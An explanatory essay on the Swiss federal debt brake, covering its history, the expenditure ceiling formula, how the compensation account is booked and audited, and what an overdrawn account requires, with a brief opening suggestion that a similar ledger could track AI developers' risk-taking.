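# The Swiss debt brake's compensation account, and what a cumulative AI risk ledger could take from it

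## The Swiss spending ceiling and why it needs a running tally

The debt brake, a fiscal rule in the Swiss constitution, caps the federal government's spending each year so that spending and receipts balance over a whole business cycle, meaning one boom and one slump. Swiss voters accepted the rule in December 2001, and it first applied to the 2003 budget. Officials also keep a running tally, the compensation account (*Ausgleichskonto*), of how far each year's spending ended above or below what the rule allowed. If the tally falls below zero, later caps must come down. A similar tally could count the risk that developers of artificial intelligence take beyond an agreed limit, provided that somebody can estimate the risk.

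### Federal debt before the brake

Switzerland had a constitutional duty to pay down federal debt for more than forty years before it had the debt brake. The two world wars had left the Confederation, the Swiss federal state, with debts of 9 billion francs, about half of GDP. In 1957 the Federal Council, the seven-member executive, still thought this untenable and proposed a new Article 42bis. Its two sentences required the Confederation to pay off the shortfall in its balance sheet and to take the state of the economy into account when doing so. Voters accepted it in May 1958.

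The article seemed to work in the 1960s, when the Confederation ran a surplus in nearly every year. But in the *Botschaft zur Schuldenbremse* (2000), the dispatch that put the debt brake before parliament, the Federal Council (Bundesrat) itself attributed this to exceptionally strong growth. Federal spending rose by 11.4% a year over the same decade, which shows little restraint. Growth broke off with the recession of 1975, and from then on the article had no visible effect. Debt rose from 11.3 billion francs in 1970 to more than 100 billion at the end of 1999. Most of the increase came in the last nine years, when debt nearly trebled and climbed from 12.1% of GDP to about 26%.

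Some of this was bad luck. According to the Federal Council's *The Swiss debt brake* (2013), a review of the rule's first ten years, the economy stagnated from 1991 to 1996, and later in the decade the Confederation had to put money into the pension funds of its own staff, the railways and the post office. Some of it was bookkeeping, as Beljean and Geier point out in *The Swiss Debt Brake* (2013), because pension liabilities newly appeared on the balance sheet in those years and raised the face value of the debt. Both men worked for the Federal Finance Administration, which runs the federal budget, so they had no reason to play down the problem their own rule was meant to solve.

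Much of the deficit was still structural, meaning that it would have remained in a normal economy. In Beljean and Geier's figures, the deficit starts to rise sharply around 1990, in the middle of a boom. Politicians had spent the high receipts of the good years on new tasks, and they had to make cuts when the recession came. Over the 1990s, spending grew about twice as fast as GDP.

The Federal Council's review gives two reasons why this keeps happening. Raising the main federal taxes requires a constitutional change, which the people and the cantons (the 26 member states) must approve, whereas parliament can usually raise spending by a simple majority. It is also easier to allow a deficit in a recession than to insist on the matching surplus afterwards.

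Article 42bis offered very little protection against such pressures. It set no amount for any year, no law specified how to implement it, and there were no consequences if the debt rose. It would have been hard to show that any one budget broke the rule. In its brochure *The debt brake*, the Federal Finance Administration calls the old duty a "dead letter" and considers this common in politics, where everyone agrees on a principle but there is always a reason to depart from it in the case at hand.

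In June 1998 voters accepted the next rule, the "2001 budget target", which required the deficit to fall to at most 2% of receipts by 2001. The Federal Council's review attributes the failure of all earlier attempts to a lack of rigour and of sanctions, but the 2001 target did have a sanction, since the Council and parliament had to make savings within a fixed time if the government missed it. The Council's dispatch instead objected that the target limited deficits but never required a surplus, so a government could meet it every year and still borrow indefinitely. In good years high receipts could hide a growing structural deficit, which would hit the limit only in the next recession, the worst time to correct it. And because the limit was a share of receipts, it tightened as receipts fell. The target was a stopgap that was to lapse once a permanent rule replaced it, and its record is too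 short to count as a failure.

### The vote of 2001 and Article 126

The Federal Council based the permanent rule partly on the deficit rule that the canton of St Gallen has had since 1929. St Gallen's parliament may budget for only a small deficit on current spending, and if the accounts show a deficit that the canton's reserves cannot cover, the amount counts against the budget of the year after next. The Federal Council stressed that St Gallen applies the test to the accounts, since a test applied only to the budget would reward optimistic assumptions. It adopted this correction after the fact, but capped spending instead of controlling the balance as St Gallen does, because politicians decide spending, while receipts depend on the economy and on tax rates that voters largely control.

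Parliament passed the proposal on 22 June 2001, by 34 votes to 6 in the Council of States (the chamber of the cantons) and 127 to 64 in the National Council. In a referendum on 2 December 2001, 84.7% of voters approved it, with a majority in every canton.

The text the Swiss voted on, the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesbeschluss über eine Schuldenbremse* (2001), gives Article 126 of the constitution five paragraphs. The first, which was already in the constitution, states the principle that the Confederation keeps its spending and receipts in balance over time. The other four replaced a paragraph that contained the duty, dating from 1958, to pay off the shortfall. The Swiss therefore replaced an order to reduce the debt, which nobody had enforced, with a more modest rule that was only meant to stop it from growing. If debt stays constant in francs while the economy grows, it still shrinks as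 a share of GDP.

Paragraph 2 sets the expenditure ceiling, the most that parliament may approve in the budget, based on expected receipts and adjusted for the economic situation. Paragraph 3 lets parliament raise the ceiling for exceptional needs, but only with a majority of all the members of each chamber, which is harder to reach than a majority of those who vote. For example, the 2023 budget decree published by the Eidgenössische Finanzverwaltung (the Federal Finance Administration) sets an ordinary ceiling of 80.7 billion francs and adds 5.7 billion for exceptional needs.

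The compensation account derives from paragraph 4. If the spending shown in the accounts exceeds the ceiling, the Confederation must make up for the excess in the following years. Paragraph 5 leaves the details to a statute, the Financial Budget Act. Gesley (2016) translated the relevant articles into English in *Switzerland*, a guide for the US Law Library of Congress.

The act splits the budget into ordinary and extraordinary parts. Ordinary spending must fit under the ceiling of paragraph 2. Extraordinary spending is what parliament exempts under paragraph 3 because of events outside federal control, a change in accounting or a one-off peak in payments. A second tally, the amortisation account, tracks it. Extraordinary receipts, such as money from selling shares in a state company, are also left out of the calculation so that a windfall cannot raise the ceiling.

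### The formula

The act turns paragraph 2 into a multiplication:

expenditure ceiling = expected receipts × cyclical factor

cyclical factor = trend GDP ÷ expected GDP

Both GDP figures are adjusted for inflation. Trend GDP is an estimate of what GDP would be without the economy's ups and downs. Officials calculate it by applying a smoothing filter to 24 years of figures. It reflects average use of the economy's capacity, not full employment. A trend based on full employment would almost always be above actual GDP, and so would almost always permit a deficit.

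Suppose trend GDP is 800 billion francs and the Confederation would collect 80 billion in a normal year. In a weak year, forecasters expect GDP of 784 billion, 2% below trend, and receipts of 78.4 billion. The cyclical factor is 800 ÷ 784, or about 1.02. The ceiling is therefore 80 billion, so the government may run a deficit of 1.6 billion. In a boom year, they expect GDP of 816 billion and receipts of 81.6 billion. The factor is 800 ÷ 816, or about 0.98. The ceiling is again 80 billion, so the government must run a surplus of 1.6 billion.

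Spending is the same in both years, and only the balance changes. The rule is meant to spare the government from cutting programmes when a recession reduces tax receipts, and to stop it from spending the extra receipts of a boom. Spending stays exactly the same only if receipts rise and fall in proportion to GDP. The formula assumes they do, and according to Beljean and Geier, empirical tests support this. They concede that a more refined method might do slightly better, but they would not want one that voters and politicians cannot follow.

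The factor depends on the level of GDP, not its growth. After a recession, the economy may be growing fast but still be below trend, and the formula keeps allowing a deficit until GDP has caught up.

In practice, the factor can be very close to 1. The Eidgenössische Finanzverwaltung's *Aktualisierte Haushaltszahlen 2026–2028* (2025), a table of updated budget figures, lists expected receipts of 90.1 billion francs and a factor of 1.004 for 2026. This sets the ceiling at 90.4 billion and allows a deficit of less than half a billion. With a factor this close to 1, the ceiling depends far more on the receipts forecast than on the adjustment for the business cycle.

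### A budget year

The Federal Finance Administration does the calculations, the Federal Council proposes and parliament decides. The division between Council and parliament comes from the constitution and is, in substance, older than the debt brake. Under Article 183 of the *Federal Constitution of 18 April 1999 of the Swiss Confederation*, the Council drafts the budget and draws up the accounts. Under Article 167, parliament determines spending, adopts the budget and approves the accounts.

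The brake did change the order of work inside the government. Previously, as Beljean and Geier describe it, each office submitted its spending requests, and the finance minister had a few weeks between April and June to push the total down against six colleagues who all had projects of their own. Now the total comes first, and the ministries divide it up.

The 2026 budget illustrates the timetable. The Administration's table with the ceiling of 90.4 billion francs dates from 12 February 2025. The Federal Council sent parliament its draft, the *Botschaft zum Voranschlag 2026* (2025), on 20 August 2025. Parliament decides in the winter session, at the end of the year. During the budget year, the government can ask for supplementary credits, and the ceiling applies to these as well. The Council can't close the 2026 accounts until 2027. According to Gesley, the Federal Audit Office considers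 it part of its job to check that the accounts comply with the debt brake.

A change in accounting affects comparisons between years. Until 2022, the figures behind the rule came from the financing statement, which records money received and paid out. Since the 2023 budget, they have come from the income statement and the investment account, as the business federation economiesuisse (2022) explains.

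### What a ceiling on forecasts leaves open

About two years pass between the first calculation of a ceiling and the final accounts for that year, and every number in the formula is a forecast. Even the GDP figures for past years are provisional, since the final Swiss estimates arrive two years late. The Bundesrat admitted that a slump can be told from a lasting slowdown only long afterwards, and gave the 1990s as its example.

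The dispatch compared budgeted and actual receipts for 1988 to 1999 and found that the budgets had underestimated receipts by about 3 billion francs in total, or 250 million a year. It took this as a sign that the method was reliable in the long run, although estimates for single years had missed by billions. On 30 September 2002 the Federal Council adopted its draft for the 2003 budget, the first under the debt brake, believing that it complied. Within weeks it had to lower expected receipts by about 1 billion, and early in 2003 the accounts for 2002 showed receipts some 4 billion below that year's budget. These were honest errors, made because the forecasters had not anticipated the economic downturn.

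Spending can also differ from the budget, and a receipts forecast can be deliberately wrong. A parliament that wants to spend more can raise the ceiling without breaking the rule if it can get a higher receipts forecast. If the ceiling is 80 billion francs and the forecast is 1% too high, spending ends up about 0.8 billion above what actual receipts would have justified. Over ten years, this would add about 8 billion francs to the Confederation's debt, even though every budget complied with paragraph 2.

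A yearly check of the accounts would find each of these misses, but on its own it could not show whether they were honest errors or part of a consistent bias. Some error is unavoidable, and it makes little sense to cut spending after every bad forecast when next year's may err in the other direction. As the Federal Council argued when it designed the account, honest errors should roughly cancel over time, so their sum stays near a stable level, whereas errors that lean one way accumulate. Telling the two apart, and working out how much must be made good under paragraph 4, requires adding up the misses from year to year. The compensation account is that running total, a statistic kept outside the federal books that contains no money.

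## How each year's result is booked to the account

Article 16 of the Financial Budget Act, the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über den eidgenössischen Finanzhaushalt* (2005), sets the booking rules. After Parliament approves the year's accounts, officials recalculate that year's expenditure ceiling using the ordinary receipts the Confederation actually collected instead of those it had expected. If the Confederation spent more than the recalculated ceiling, they debit the difference to the compensation account, and if it spent less, they credit the difference.

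In practice, the Federal Finance Administration calculates the new balance and prints it in the accounts before parliament votes on them. For example, the 2024 accounts that the Federal Council submitted on 21 March 2025 already contained the balance for the end of 2024. This is in line with Article 9b of the act, in force since 2022, under which officials update the balance as part of the annual accounts.

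### Receipts alone, or the economy as well

Article 16 mentions only receipts, so on a literal reading the cyclical factor would stay as it was in the budget. But the Federal Council wrote in its 2013 review that the recalculation uses actual receipts and revised economic forecasts. Elsewhere in the review it mentions only receipts, as the act does.

The published accounts show that both receipts and the cyclical factor are revised at year end. The 2024 budget assumed that real GDP would grow by 1.5%, but it grew by 0.9%, according to the Federal Finance Administration's *State Financial Statements 2024* (2025). Weaker growth would normally raise the factor, but officials had also lowered their estimate of trend GDP (what the economy could produce at normal capacity), which reduces it. They now put GDP 0.6% below trend, so the re-estimated factor was 1.006, the same as in the budget. The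 Federal Council's review also has a single heading for credits from errors in forecasting receipts and the economic cycle, and errors about the cycle could not produce credits if the factor stayed fixed.

### The formula and two worked years

The booking rule is therefore:

entry = (actual ordinary receipts × re-estimated cyclical factor) − actual ordinary spending

new balance = old balance + entry

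A positive entry is a credit and a negative entry is a debit.

Suppose the budget assumes receipts of 80 billion francs and a factor of 1.005. The ceiling is 80.4 billion, and parliament plans to spend all of it. The year can then turn out better or worse than expected:

| Billion francs | Budget | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary receipts | 80.0 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| Cyclical factor | 1.005 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
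| Ceiling | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
| Ordinary spending | 80.4 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Entry in the account | | +1.4 | −0.7 |

In the good outcome, the ceiling rises by 0.6 billion because the forecasts were too cautious. The administration also spends 0.8 billion less than approved. Together, these amounts give a credit of 1.4 billion.

In the bad outcome, the ceiling falls by 1.1 billion and the administration spends only 0.4 billion less than planned, so the account is debited about 0.7 billion. A government can therefore stay within its budget and still end the year with a debit. The full deficit is 1.5 billion, but the rule allows about 0.8 billion of it because the economy is weak.

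The same two years show why the factor has to be revised along with receipts. If officials kept the budget's factor of 1.005, the credit in the good outcome would be 1.8 billion instead of 1.4 billion, and the debit in the bad outcome would be 1.1 billion instead of 0.7 billion. The government would be charged for the part of the shortfall caused by the downturn, which the debt brake is supposed to allow. A surprise recession would then count against later budgets much more heavily than one that forecasters had predicted.

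### The entry for 2023

The accounts for 2023 are a real case of a debit in a year of spending below the budgeted ceiling. Parliament had set an ordinary ceiling of 80.7 billion francs. The Confederation collected 79,296 million in ordinary receipts, and the re-estimated factor was 1.003. The calculation, with figures from the Federal Finance Administration, is:

79,296 million × 1.003 = 79,534 million

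79,534 million − 79,968 million spent = −434 million

Spending was about 0.7 billion francs below the budgeted ceiling. But receipts had fallen short, and the recalculated ceiling was about 1.2 billion lower, so spending exceeded it. The debit of 434 million reduced the account's balance from 20,477 million to 20,043 million. Because the balance was still far above zero, the debit didn't require a cut to a later ceiling.

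This calculation excludes another 1,070 million spent on people who had fled Ukraine. Parliament had declared this spending extraordinary, so the Administration booked it to the amortisation account.

The opening balance of 20,477 million is an adjusted figure. The Federal Finance Administration's *Debt brake* explains that officials changed the balance for the end of 2022 retroactively because the law had changed. Since 2023, provisions (amounts set aside for bills expected later) have counted under the debt brake when officials create or release them. The accounts list a reduction of 1,449 million by federal decree for 2022, separately from that year's result, so reconstructing the balance requires knowing about such decrees as well as the formula.

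### What makes up an entry

An entry combines forecast errors, any margin that parliament left below the ceiling, and spending that parliament approved but the administration did not make:

forecast error = recalculated ceiling − ceiling in the budget

planned margin = ceiling in the budget − planned spending

unspent amount = planned spending − actual spending

These add up to the entry, because the intermediate terms cancel.

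Forecast errors tend to follow the economy because, according to the Federal Council, forecasters often underestimate the size of economic swings. In a boom, they forecast too little in receipts and set the ceiling too low, which leads to a credit. In a downturn, they often forecast too much, which leads to a debit. These errors have a useful side effect, since low forecasts restrain spending in a boom, when restraint does least harm, and high forecasts allow more spending in a slump.

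The planned margin has usually been small. The Federal Council customarily proposed a budget tens or hundreds of millions of francs below the ceiling, so that parliament could add a few priorities without finding savings elsewhere. Any margin parliament didn't use was a planned surplus. Since 2010, planned surpluses have gone towards offsetting extraordinary spending.

The unspent amount comes mainly from unused credits. A credit here is an authorisation to spend, and federal offices have good reasons to ask for more than they need. They may not normally exceed a credit, and they can apply for a supplementary one only if something unforeseen happens. Applying takes work, and leftover money is easier to explain than a request for more, so each office adds a safety margin. Each margin is sensible, but together they tie up more money than the Confederation needs as a reserve. Offices also have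 little freedom to spend what is left, because parliament grants each credit for a particular purpose and period.

Some underspending has causes other than caution. The cantons receive fixed shares of certain federal taxes, so the Confederation pays them less when those taxes bring in less than expected. Interest costs can also be lower than budgeted. At the time of the 2013 review, the Confederation sometimes sold more of an existing bond that paid above the market rate, and buyers paid a premium for it. Officials booked the whole premium as a reduction in that year's interest spending, so a fall in interest rates could leave a large amount of the interest budget unspent.

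Supplementary credits offset unused ones. In 2024, unused credits came to 2.4% of the budget, while supplementary credits, transfers of credits and permitted overruns came to 2.2%. Ordinary spending ended only 205 million francs below budget. The spending ceiling also rose by 1,116 million, mostly because receipts were higher than expected, which brought the year's surplus to 1,321 million. The surplus went to the amortisation account under a temporary rule in force since February 2023.

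The federal government usually spends less than budgeted, but the debt brake does not guarantee this. According to the Federal Council's *Federal balance to be balanced in 2025* (2026), spending exceeded the budget in 2025 for the first time since the debt brake began, partly because of a supplementary credit for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme.

Habitual underspending makes the balance harder to interpret. Forecast errors can go either way, but unused credits nearly always raise the balance. At the time of its review, the Federal Council put the average underspend at about 1 billion francs a year. If receipts forecasts were 1% too high, they would add 0.8 billion a year to the ceiling, but with that underspend the account would still gain about 0.2 billion a year. Debt would not rise, so the rule would still have worked. But someone would have to separate the forecast errors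 from the unspent amounts to find the bias, because the balance alone would not show it.

### Booking works both ways, but correction does not

Parliament had to decide what goes into the account and what happens to the resulting balance. These decisions are easy to confuse because people use the word "symmetrical" when discussing both. The Federal Council's original plan of 2000 was the opposite of the present rule in both cases.

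The Council wanted to debit the account for overspending but not to credit it for money left over from approved budget credits. One reason was the established budget principle that unused authorisations lapse. The Council also hoped to keep the unspent money in reserve to offset exceptional spending, which had no account of its own at the time. Under this plan, the good outcome in the worked example would have produced a credit of only 0.6 billion francs, and the bad outcome a debit of 1.1 billion.

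The booking rule changed in 2003 with a savings package, after receipts had collapsed. Since then, officials have booked the whole difference between the recalculated ceiling and actual spending, whatever the reason for it. This simplified the calculation, because they no longer had to work out whether an office had underspent through deliberate saving or by accident. It also reduced the amount a future slump would debit from the account. Suppose the Confederation collects 1 billion less than expected, of which 0.2 billion would have gone to the cantons. Leaving the cyclical factor aside, the account is debited only the 0.8 billion the Confederation actually loses. The original plan would have debited the full 1 billion, because it would have counted the lower payment to the cantons as an unused credit.

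In 2001, parliament had already decided the separate question of what to do with the balance. The Council had proposed evening out both deficits and surpluses in the account, so that a deficit would lower later ceilings and a surplus would raise them or make room for tax cuts. This suited an account meant to correct errors in receipts forecasts. If forecasts had been too pessimistic for years, the government would have spent less than the constitution allowed, and the Council saw no reason why it should not catch up.

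Parliament struck out the part about surpluses to leave open the option of paying off some of the debt rather than only stabilizing it. The act therefore requires the government to remove a deficit but lets a surplus stay in the account, with no upper limit and no instructions for its use. The government cannot include a surplus in a budget or use it to raise a later ceiling, but the surplus can absorb later debits, as it did in 2023.

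Together, the two decisions had an effect that neither would have had alone. In 2001, parliament could expect the account to record mostly forecast errors and so build up no lasting surplus. Two years later, it decided to include unused credits, which almost always add to the balance, and kept the ban on spending surpluses. In 2013, the Federal Council concluded that the balance would probably keep rising.

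It discussed two ways to stop this. Parliament could allow surpluses to raise the ceiling again, perhaps by deciding every four years how much to use. Or it could raise each ceiling in advance by the average underspend and stop booking unspent funds to the account, much as in the plan of 2000. In either case, the Council wanted the account to keep a reserve for forecast errors, possibly 6% of the ceiling. It also wanted credits from earlier years to remain unavailable, because spending them would reverse debt reduction that had already taken place. It recommended neither change, since it considered further debt reduction worthwhile.

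### How the estimate of trend GDP affects the entries

Unlike receipts and spending, trend GDP has to be estimated, and the method used affects the size of every entry. At the time of the 2013 review, neither the act nor its implementing ordinance prescribed a method.

For the 2003 budget, officials used the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard way for economists to draw a smooth line through past GDP. The filter looks for the line that minimises the following sum:

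sum of (GDP − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the slope of the trend)²

The first term keeps the line close to actual GDP, and the second keeps it from bending too much. The parameter λ (lambda) sets the balance between them. A higher λ gives a straighter line, so more of each fluctuation counts as part of the business cycle. The Swiss chose 100, the value Hodrick and Prescott used for annual figures.

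The Federal Council liked this method because it was easy to follow and because deviations above and below the line cancel out. Its weakness is at the end of the series, the part that matters for a budget. Without later figures to show whether a fall in GDP was temporary, the filter bends the line towards the latest observation and treats part of a recession as a permanent loss. Economists usually add forecasts to move the end further into the future, but this did not help much in Switzerland because the forecasts for the later years were just long-run growth rates.

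In the 2003 budget, only about 40% of a revision to the economic forecast passed through to the cyclical factor. For the 2004 budget, officials changed the filter to give less weight to the actual GDP figures and left out the forecasts for the years after the budget year. The share passed through rose to about 80%.

The choice of filter can have a large effect on the account, even when the government behaves in exactly the same way. Suppose the budget assumes receipts of 80 billion francs and a factor of 1, and the government spends 80 billion as planned. GDP then turns out 1% lower than expected, and receipts fall by 1% to 79.2 billion. With the original filter, the factor rises to about 1.004 and the ceiling is 79.5 billion, so the debit to the account is nearly 0.5 billion. With the modified filter, the factor is about 1.008, the ceiling is 79.8 billion and the debit is less than 0.2 billion.

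The method has since changed again. In the 2024 accounts, the Federal Finance Administration attributes its trend GDP to a production function from SECO, the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs. A production function estimates what an economy can produce from its labour, its capital and how productively it uses them. Such estimates also need frequent revision. By early 2025, officials had changed their view of the 2022 and 2023 recovery and thought that GDP had temporarily been above trend.

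That could matter for the 2023 debit of 434 million francs, which was calculated with a factor of 1.003, meaning GDP was estimated to be slightly below trend. Each change of 0.001 in the factor moves the entry by about 79 million francs. A factor of exactly 1 would have raised the debit to 672 million, and a factor of 1.009 would have produced a small credit. Yet the 2024 accounts repeat the original factor and debit. Officials evidently re-estimate the state of the economy when they draw up a year's accounts and do not revise the entry afterwards, even when they later learn more. This keeps the account's balance from changing with every GDP revision, but it also leaves known errors in the balance.

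A trend estimate that is too high year after year would be a more serious problem, because the error would not show up in the account. If officials overestimated trend GDP by 1% every year, both the budget and the recalculated ceiling would allow an unjustified deficit of about 0.8 billion francs, so the entry would be zero while debt kept rising. The Hodrick-Prescott filter gives some protection because its deviations from trend cancel out, but only within a single set of estimates. The account uses the newest estimate from each year, and the deviations from those estimates are not guaranteed to cancel.

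### Who publishes and audits the tally

Since 2022, the annual accounts have had to include a formal proof of compliance with the debt brake. Under Article 9b, the proof must use receipts, the cyclical factor and spending to show whether the government has kept to the rule, and it must list ordinary and extraordinary amounts separately. A reader can therefore check the result with simple arithmetic. For 2023 and 2024, multiplying receipts by the published three-decimal factor gives the published ceiling to the nearest million francs.

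The Federal Finance Administration's *Publication of state financial statements for 2025* (2026) gives the timetable for the 2025 accounts. The Federal Council announced provisional results on 18 February 2026 and adopted the final figures for parliament on 20 March. The Administration published the accounts online three days later. Its web page *Compliance with the debt brake* (2026) explains where surpluses and deficits currently go and links to longer data series.

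The Federal Audit Office (EFK) examines the accounts before parliament approves them. For 2023, when the revised act first applied to the accounts, the EFK's *Prüfung der Jahresrechnung des Bundes 2023* noted the structural deficit of 434 million francs and recommended approval without reservation. It also noted that the revised act defines receipts and spending more broadly, and that the Confederation now records direct federal tax when it becomes due. Auditors can check receipts and spending against tax claims, invoices and payments. They can also check the arithmetic behind trend GDP, but no document shows whether the estimate is right.

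## What an overdrawn account requires

If the balance is negative after officials book the year's entry, the account is overdrawn, and the Confederation must spend less than the formula allows until it has made up the shortfall. A positive balance has no consequences. Articles 17 and 18 of the Financial Budget Act, which the federal parliament passed in 2005, set out the procedure.

The first paragraph of Article 17 requires the Confederation to make up a shortfall over several years by lowering the ceilings of later budgets, but it sets no deadline or minimum annual amount. Under the second paragraph, if the shortfall exceeds 6% of total spending in the past financial year, the Confederation must eliminate the part above 6% within the following three financial years.

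The 6% test applies to the accumulated balance, so a series of small debits can trigger the deadline, as can one very bad year. The main text of Gesley's guide wrongly describes it as a test of how far spending exceeds the ceiling, although the translation of Article 17 in its appendix is correct.

### A shortfall of 6 billion francs

Suppose the Confederation spent 80 billion francs last year and the account stands at −6 billion. The threshold is 6% of 80 billion, or 4.8 billion. The government must eliminate the 1.2 billion above the threshold within three years, or 0.4 billion a year if it spreads the reduction evenly, but it has no deadline for the other 4.8 billion.

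A lower ceiling refills the account because the government spends less than the formula would have allowed. The Bundesrat's dispatch of 2000 illustrates this with a diagram in which lower spending produces a credit. If all forecasts are correct and the formula gives 80 billion each year, the repayment looks like this:

| Billion francs | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling under the formula | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
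| Reduction | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Spending | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| Entry in the account | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Balance at year end | −5.6 | −5.2 | −4.8 |

The threshold changes with spending, and Article 17 does not specify whether such a change counts towards the repayment. If spending grew by 3% a year, the threshold would be about 5.2 billion after three years, and more than a third of the 1.2 billion would have dropped below it without any savings.

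The three-year deadline can also leave only two budgets in which to make the cuts. If the account crosses the threshold at the end of 2030, the three financial years are 2031, 2032 and 2033. But parliament adopts the 2031 budget in December 2030, before anyone knows the final balance. Unless the government finds savings during 2031, it must cut 0.6 billion from each of the 2032 and 2033 budgets.

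### Why most of the shortfall has no date

The Bundesrat avoided fixed amounts and dates. It argued that the right pace depends on the economic outlook and on how large a savings package is reasonable, and it wanted to leave parliament as much room as possible. The 6% threshold was a safeguard for very large shortfalls. Without it, a government could have used the account to get around the spending ceiling.

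According to the dispatch, spending overruns would be no more than a few hundred million francs in most years, whereas receipts forecasts could be wrong by several billion. With the 2000 budget of about 47 billion, the threshold would be about 2.8 billion. A government was therefore much more likely to cross it through a bad forecast than by ignoring the limits parliament had set.

### Finding the savings

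Lowering the ceiling sets only a total, so somebody still has to decide what to cut. Under Article 18, the Federal Council first makes the savings within its own powers. If it also needs changes to the law, it proposes them to parliament and must respect the cantons' rights to take part in the process.

The Council can also freeze credits that parliament has already approved, including budget credits, which cover a single year, and commitment credits, which let an office take on longer obligations. It can't use a freeze to withhold money that a statute guarantees or that the Confederation has definitively promised to a particular recipient. Cutting a statutory subsidy therefore requires a new law.

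The government originally considered giving itself more power. Two drafts it sent out for consultation in 1995 would have let the Council cut subsidies by up to 30% if the Confederation missed its target. Most respondents wanted a larger role for parliament, but a strong minority thought the limit could not work unless the Council had such powers. Many cantons would accept the cuts only if the Confederation made equal sacrifices in its own operations and loosened the conditions attached to its money. Article 18 leaves the decision on new laws to parliament.

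Some spending is much easier to cut than the rest. According to the dispatch, about 18% of federal spending went to interest and the cantons' shares of federal taxes, which the government could not cut. In the savings packages of 1992, 1993, 1994 and 1998, between a quarter and a third of the cuts fell on investment, although it made up only 11% to 16% of spending. Fewer legal commitments protect investment, and cuts to it take effect sooner.

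Beljean and Geier found no lasting damage to investment under the debt brake. Investment averaged 12.0% of federal spending from the 1980s to 2002 and 12.2% from 2003 to 2011. But these figures are little evidence of Article 17's effects, since the government did not have to repay a shortfall in the account in any of those years.

Higher taxes can also help restore the account. Alliance Sud, a Swiss campaign group on development policy, writes that the government can use additional revenue or spending cuts. Article 17 mentions only lower ceilings, but extra revenue raises the ceiling from which the government subtracts the repayment. If a tax increase brings in 0.4 billion francs in a normal year, the ceiling rises from 80 billion to 80.4 billion, and the government can still spend 80 billion after a repayment of 0.4 billion. Tax increases are rarely quick, because raising the maximum rates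 of the main federal taxes requires a popular vote.

### The procedure above 6%

Once the overdraft exceeds the threshold, parliament must decide on the Council's bills in the session in which it receives them, declare the resulting laws urgent and put them into force immediately. Its savings must also match the total that the Council proposes. According to the dispatch, parliament can still change where the savings come from. If the Council wants to save 0.4 billion francs on farming, parliament can take half of that from defence instead, but the total must still be 0.4 billion.

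The Bundesrat took the fast procedure from the 2001 budget target, the stopgap rule that preceded the debt brake. Normally, a new federal law can't take effect until opponents have had 100 days to collect signatures for a referendum. Under Article 165 of the constitution, an urgent law takes effect at once, but it needs a majority of all members in each chamber and must have an expiry date. If opponents collect enough signatures, the law lapses after a year unless voters have approved it by then. Parliament can therefore use the fast procedure to make cuts in time for the deadline, but the cuts may not last.

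It also depends on the Federal Council. Parliament must match the Council's total, but Article 18 provides no remedy if the Council proposes too little.

Below the threshold, parliament can take its time over the Council's bills and can amend or reject them. It must still keep the budget under whatever reduced ceiling applies, but no provision sets how large the reduction must be in a given year.

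### What stands behind the duty

The duty to repay comes from paragraph 4 of Article 126 of the constitution, but the threshold, the three-year deadline and the procedure are only in the act. The only sanction is the lower ceiling, although the Federal Finance Administration's brochure describes a "clear sanction mechanism". The debt brake provisions do not provide for fines or removal from office.

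No court can enforce the duty. Beljean and Geier attribute this to Switzerland's lack of a constitutional court. Switzerland does have a Federal Supreme Court, but under Article 189 of the constitution nobody can challenge acts of parliament or the Federal Council there unless a statute allows it. Article 190 also requires the courts to apply federal statutes, even ones that conflict with the constitution. According to Gesley, the Federal Audit Office checks compliance and reports its findings.

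Parliament can also change the act by a majority of those voting, although opponents can force a referendum. It passed the original debt brake provisions in 2001 by 35 votes to 6 in the Council of States and 130 to 62 in the National Council. It amended them in 2009 and again in 2022, when it added a temporary provision that expressly departs from the booking rule in Article 16. Oddly, parliament needs a majority of all its members to raise the ceiling for a single year, but a smaller majority could be enough to rewrite the repayment rules.

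Parliament can't remove the constitutional duty by ordinary law, because that would require the approval of the people and the cantons. Replacing the three-year deadline with a ten-year one would still be compatible with paragraph 4, which only refers to "subsequent years". Simply cancelling a shortfall would be much harder to reconcile with it, but no court could strike down a law that did so.

The Bundesrat knew that weak sanctions could undermine a fiscal rule. In its dispatch, it noted that the United States had not always kept to the budget limits in the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, and attributed this largely to the type and credibility of the sanctions. Switzerland has relied on political support. According to Beljean and Geier, the debt brake owes its credibility to the large majority in the 2001 referendum and to continuing public support for cautious budgets.

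Beljean and Geier cite a poll, commissioned by the business federation economiesuisse, in which 44% of respondents considered public debt too high. They note that support of this kind usually appears when people discuss sound finances in general, without reference to specific spending. An overdrawn account would lead to specific cuts, which such polls don't cover. Public support makes it politically difficult to abandon the rule openly, but it is much less certain to protect an unpopular savings package.

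### Repayment in a recession

In its 2013 review, the Federal Council conceded that the duty to eliminate a shortfall could in theory conflict with the state of the economy. This concern is serious because accounts are most likely to become overdrawn when a downturn surprises forecasters, and the deadline would then start when the economy is already weak.

The dispatch gives an example from 1993, when receipts were 3.9 billion francs below budget, or about 10% of spending. The Bundesrat thought this would very probably have pushed the account over the threshold. If the account had started at zero and taken the whole debit, it would have exceeded the threshold by about 1.5 billion, and the Confederation would have had to save that amount between 1994 and 1996, while the economy was stagnating. The example probably overstates the debit, since a weak economy would have raised the cyclical factor.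 It also leaves out any balance from earlier years.

Several features of the rule soften the conflict. The three-year deadline applies only to the part above 6%, and the cyclical factor still applies during repayment. In the earlier example of a weak year, with receipts of 78.4 billion francs, the formula allowed a deficit of 1.6 billion, so the government could still run a deficit of 1.2 billion after repaying 0.4 billion. The repayment is 0.5% of the budget, which is unlikely to do much harm to the economy.

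In a severe recession, parliament can also raise the ceiling for exceptional needs. This allows extra spending, which is recorded in the second account. The repayment is still required, because Article 17 also applies to raised ceilings.

Colombier (2006), in *Die Schweizer Schuldenbremse*, examined the broader criticism that the debt brake can't both stabilise debt and support the economy in a slump. He accepted some of the criticism but concluded that the rule could do both. He had also written for the Federal Finance Administration, so his assessment is not entirely independent.

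The 2001 target had more flexible deadlines. The decree for it (Bundesversammlung 1997) allowed parliament to extend them by up to two years in total if the economy required it. Article 17 has no such clause, so parliament would have to change the act to get more time.

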